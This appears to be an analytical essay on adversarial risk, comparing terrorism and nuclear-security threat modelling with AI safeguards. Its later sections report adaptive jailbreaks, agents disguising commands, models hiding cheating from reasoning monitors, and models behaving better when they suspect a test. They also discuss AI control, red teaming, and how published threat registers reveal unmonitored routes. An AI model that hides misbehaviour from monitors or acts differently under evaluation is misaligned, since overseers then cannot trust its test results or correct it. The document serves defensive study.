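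Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and others defended the use of probabilities in a paper listed in the contents of GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*. They disputed the committee's conclusion and pointed out that intelligence agencies constantly gather evidence about terrorists' motives and abilities. When analysts estimate the probability of an attack, they can use that evidence and take account of what the terrorists know.

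Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts don't. They gave small numerical examples, which are enough to refute the claim that the method works in general but can't show how often it goes wrong in practice. Acting on an estimate can also undermine it. If a low figure for one site leads the defender to move its guards elsewhere, the site becomes a better target. DHS still needed some way to divide its budget among 28 agents.

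Later reports give each side some support. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) calls adaptive adversaries a significant challenge for traditional methods, but says that probabilistic risk assessment can explore how such adversaries interact. Earlier reports from the same institution had mostly concluded that such methods could not model an adversary's intentions. A 2016 report on the Fukushima accident accepted that they might be able to, which the National Academies describe as a notable shift. DHS continued to use event trees for nuclear terrorism.

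The follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), weakens the defenders' main argument. It reports that American intelligence agencies, for long-standing reasons of oversight, do not analyse how adversaries interact with the United States' own plans and choices. Intelligence may therefore reveal much more about what a group wants and can do than about how it would respond to a new defence, which is what those planning the defence need to know.

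The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. An event tree is a reasonable way to calculate what happens once an attacker has chosen a route. Analysts go wrong when they give that choice a fixed probability and use the result to decide which route to close.

### Plutonium as a reason to dig

Repository programmes avoided this problem because their rules exclude deliberate intrusion. Yet some of the material they bury is valuable to people who want a weapon. According to the National Academies, a 1967 report to the US Atomic Energy Commission warned that terrorists might obtain plutonium or enriched uranium and build a crude bomb. After the Soviet Union collapsed, thieves took kilograms of these materials from poorly guarded sites.

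Spent fuel protects itself at first because its radiation would quickly kill anyone who handled it without heavy shielding. Much of that radiation comes from caesium-137, which has a half-life of about 30 years. After 300 years, or ten half-lives, about a thousandth of the caesium is left:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

At that point the fuel is much easier to handle, but about 99% of its plutonium-239 remains. The National Academy's committee on Yucca Mountain saw no basis for relying on any institution beyond a few centuries, so the guards may disappear at about the same time as most of the radiation. Radiation does not protect the surplus plutonium going to WIPP, because earlier processing separated it from the most radioactive waste. DOE dilutes it with other material to make recovery harder.

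Markers and archives make accidental drilling less likely, but a deliberate intruder can use them to find where to dig. The intruder might also dissolve the salt instead of excavating it, which would be an unlisted route C. Tracy says earlier studies overlooked this possibility at WIPP.

None of this makes burial a bad choice. A surface store is easier to reach than a repository 655 metres down, and thieves will compare the two. But if governments guard their surface stores better and stop watching closed repositories, thieves will have more reason to consider drilling. A performance assessment that assumes today's drilling rate cannot account for this, because that rate reflects people looking for oil and minerals.

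### Designing against a prescribed attacker

Nuclear security specialists deal differently with people whose plans they can't predict. They write a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's defences must be able to defeat. The idea came from a study for the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, after the attack on the Munich Olympics and a series of hijackings. American nuclear power plants still use it, according to the National Academies. The public part of the American rule describes well-trained attackers who may strike in several groups, are willing to die and have help from an insider. The regulator keeps details such as their number and weapons confidential.

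A design basis threat resembles the prescribed borehole at Yucca Mountain, since in both cases a regulator fixes something that nobody can forecast. But the Yucca Mountain rule specifies the route, down to the kind of drill, while a design basis threat specifies the attackers' abilities and leaves the route up to them. In the example of routes A, B and C, the defender would have to stop an attacker with those abilities on any route the attacker could find. Operators then test their defences with mock attacks, in which a trained team looks for a way in.

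Critics have several objections:

- The regulator may choose an attacker that operators can afford to stop. In 2006 congressional auditors criticised the US regulator for changing a draft after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. They said it looked as though cost had influenced the description of the threat.
- Real attackers may exceed the description. The attacks of 11 September 2001 involved several trained teams whose members were prepared to die, and the US government tightened its requirements afterwards. American operators also need not defend against enemy states. Russia's seizure of the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia sites in Ukraine shows that states do take nuclear facilities, though no plant's guards could be expected to stop an army.
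- Realistic mock attacks are expensive and disruptive, so sites can hold only a few, as the National Academies point out. A site that defeats one team on one night may have been lucky.
- A pass-or-fail standard gives an operator no credit for stopping a stronger attacker than the rule requires, and so little reason to try.

The second objection is the most serious, since attackers can also improve after the regulator has written the description. But the regulator can correct the description by changing a few numbers, and doesn't need to have thought of every route.

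### People who attack AI safeguards

AI developers face people who adapt much faster than nuclear thieves do. Someone who wants a model to help with a crime can try one wording, read the refusal and try another a few seconds later. People also share wordings that work.

Developers have often tested their safeguards against fixed collections of known attacks. In 2025 researchers retested a range of published defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, and against instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Many of the defences had stopped almost every attack in their original tests, but most failed most of the time when the researchers designed attacks for each defence and kept adjusting them. The original tests had measured how well the defences blocked known attacks, much as the analyst in the example relied on a past 80:20 split.

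The researchers had advantages that many criminals lack, including detailed knowledge of the defences and plenty of attempts. A company can also ban an account that sends a thousand suspicious prompts. The results are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary users get through, but they are still a reason to distrust a safeguard that nobody has attacked in this way.

Adaptation also affects estimates of harm. Touzet and colleagues note that analyses based on a model's capabilities often leave out how attackers behave and which targets they choose. Suppose an AI tool doubles the chance that an extortion attempt succeeds. An analyst who holds the number of attempts constant will expect twice the damage. If the better odds also attract twice as many attempts, the damage will quadruple. Victims may then invest in better defences and reduce the damage. An estimate that multiplies attempts,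 success rate and damage as if they were independent leaves out these responses by attackers and victims.

### AI systems that adapt

The AI system itself may also respond to its safeguards. This can happen in three ways, which call for different precautions.

An agent can adapt while working, as OpenAI's agents did when they rebuilt their message board. Some practised disguising their commands, adapting to a defence that did not exist.

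Training can also produce adaptation without the model planning it. If developers reward a model for passing a check, training strengthens whatever behaviour passes, including behaviour that the check does not detect. In experiments published in 2025, researchers penalised models when their reasoning mentioned cheating, and some models learned to cheat without mentioning it. Using a monitor in training may therefore make it less reliable.

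A model may also behave differently when it appears to be in a test. Recent models often remark in their reasoning that a situation looks like an evaluation, and in some evaluations they do so in most cases. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the developer will measure this rate:

0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

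The measured rate of 0.5% is ten times too low. These figures are invented, and a model that mentions a test may not behave better because of it. Researchers can investigate by making tests more realistic, or by altering the internal activity that accompanies the model's suspicion of a test and seeing whether its behaviour gets worse. Until they do, a good test result is weak evidence that a threat can be dropped from a register.

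Developers have far more control over an AI system than over a human attacker. They can decide what access a model gets, put it in the same situation thousands of times, examine its internal activity and retrain it. Their main disadvantage is scale, because thousands of agents running the same model share its weaknesses. A route that one agent finds may work for all of them, especially if they can communicate.

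### Modelling the attacker's reply

Cox recommended models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the least bad response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes the paper as calling them valuable practical approaches. The earlier network example shows how they can change a decision. Suppose the defender can afford either Plan 1, described above, or Plan 2, which spreads the money over both routes.

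| | Success on route A | Success on route B | Average with the old 80:20 split | Result if attackers choose the better route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Plan 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Plan 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An analyst who keeps the old split will choose Plan 1, but one who expects attackers to switch routes will choose Plan 2, which leaves them no better route.

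Real attackers may not notice a new defence or may have reasons to keep using a familiar route. Adversarial risk analysis allows for this by giving probabilities to the attacker's goals, beliefs and knowledge, and working out the likely choices from those. Suppose there is a probability q that the attackers notice and switch, and otherwise they keep to the old split. The chance of success under Plan 1 is then:

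0.10q + 0.06(1 − q) = 0.06 + 0.04q

This exceeds Plan 2's 0.08 when q is greater than 0.5, so the defender only needs to judge whether switching is more likely than not.

According to the National Academies, this kind of analysis suits a small number of opponents whose goals and abilities the analyst knows fairly well, such as a particular state. It is hard to use for opportunistic terrorists and can require a lot of computation. The report describes a related model of the Philippine government's campaign against an insurgent group on Mindanao. The modellers represented each side's decisions over three years, with advice from the Philippine and US armies, and compared the results with what had happened. Few developers know their attackers that well, but they may know their own models better, since they can observe how an agent responds when they close a route.

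These models allow for attackers who change their behaviour, but they can't add a route that the analyst has not listed. If the attacker knows route C, both plans leave a 40% chance of success, and the model gives no reason to prefer either.

### Red teams and worst cases

Open-ended red teaming is the most direct way to look for route C. The defender asks a group to think like the adversary and attack the system in any way they can. The National Academies recommend red teaming for exposing weaknesses and challenging assumptions. War games, in which players respond to one another's moves, can show how a defence changes an opponent's choices. But a game usually follows only one of many possible sequences of events, and neither method gives the probability of an attack.

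A red team that finds an open route gives the defender something definite to fix, but finding none is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on how long the team looked. In the system with 100 routes and five open ones, a team that tries 17 routes at random has a 39% chance of missing all five. If it tries 50, the chance falls to about 3%. These figures assume that the team can imagine every route and is equally likely to try each one. A team drawn from the developer's own staff may share the blind spots of the people who wrote the list. Real attackers can also keep trying long after the team's contract ends.

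Developers could combine red teaming with a prescribed attacker. A regulator might require safeguards to withstand five skilled people who have a month, a full description of the safeguards and the best AI model that anyone can download. The team would choose its own methods, and its fixed resources would let outsiders compare developers' results. The regulator would have to raise the standard often, because a downloadable model a year from now will make the same five people more capable. For an AI system that may itself be the adversary, the regulator could specify the system's access and computing budget and have the developer train it to defeat the safeguards.

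A more cautious approach is to assume that the adversary always makes the best possible choice. In an approach called AI control, some AI researchers test safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying to get around them. The developer then doesn't have to establish what the model would do by itself, which is useful when the model may recognise tests.

Worst-case assumptions can also lead to poor decisions, and they cover only what somebody has thought of. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises US officials for concentrating on the worst case while neglecting its probability. It estimates the increase in domestic security spending in the decade after 2001 at more than a trillion dollars and judges the increase excessive. The National Academies found that American officials often relied on either the worst case or the most likely one when making nuclear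 decisions, which limited their options and could hide rare events with severe consequences.

Caution in one place can also weaken a defence elsewhere. The National Academies give the example of a radiation detector so sensitive that it keeps raising false alarms, until staff ignore it or switch it off. The same could happen to a monitor that flags every unusual command from thousands of coding agents.

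Worst-case assumptions are more useful for comparing defences than for estimating risk. Suppose the defender of the network could instead buy an alarm that halves the attackers' success on every route, listed or not. Against attackers who know only A and B, the alarm is worse than either plan, since A would still work 15% of the time. Against an attacker who has found route C, the alarm reduces the chance of success from 40% to 20%, while both plans leave it at 40%. "What if" cases use this reasoning, which favours defences that don't depend on knowing the route. For coding agents, one such defence is the ability to halt every job quickly.

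### Publishing the list

Waste programmes lose little by publishing their FEP catalogues, because the rock around a repository doesn't react to what they publish. An attacker, however, can learn from a published threat register which routes the defender has closed, which it has knowingly left open and, by elimination, which it may have missed. AI systems could learn the same things if the register ended up in their training data.

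The harm depends on how hard it is to search without the list. In the system with 100 routes, an attacker who had the list of 95 closed routes could go straight to one of the other five and save about 16 attempts. That saving matters much more if each attempt means breaking into a guarded building than if each one is a prompt that costs a few cents. Secrecy therefore protects a developer's internal network better than a public chatbot, which thousands of people can probe without the register.

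Entries also differ in how much they reveal to an attacker. "We dropped this threat because our model failed a public test" reveals almost nothing useful, while "We do not monitor this channel because it would be too expensive" shows an attacker where to try. A developer could publish the first kind of entry in full. For the second, it could publish only the subject and the name of the outside body that had read the reason.

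Nuclear regulators already divide design basis threats this way, publishing a general description and keeping the details confidential. The public can see what sort of attacker the rule covers but can't judge whether the numbers are high enough. Someone independent of the regulator, with access to the details, has to judge that, and the auditors' criticism in 2006 suggests that the regulator's own assessment is not always enough.

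Secrecy can also keep reviewers from getting the information they need to check an analysis. In its bioterrorism assessment, DHS divided every result by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, and it left the constant out of the report. The National Academies committee therefore couldn't reproduce the results. It pointed out that cutting the expected casualties from every agent to a third would leave all the published scores unchanged. The scores were already classified, so hiding the constant added no obvious protection, and it prevented readers with clearance from seeing how large the risks were or whether a defence had reduced them.
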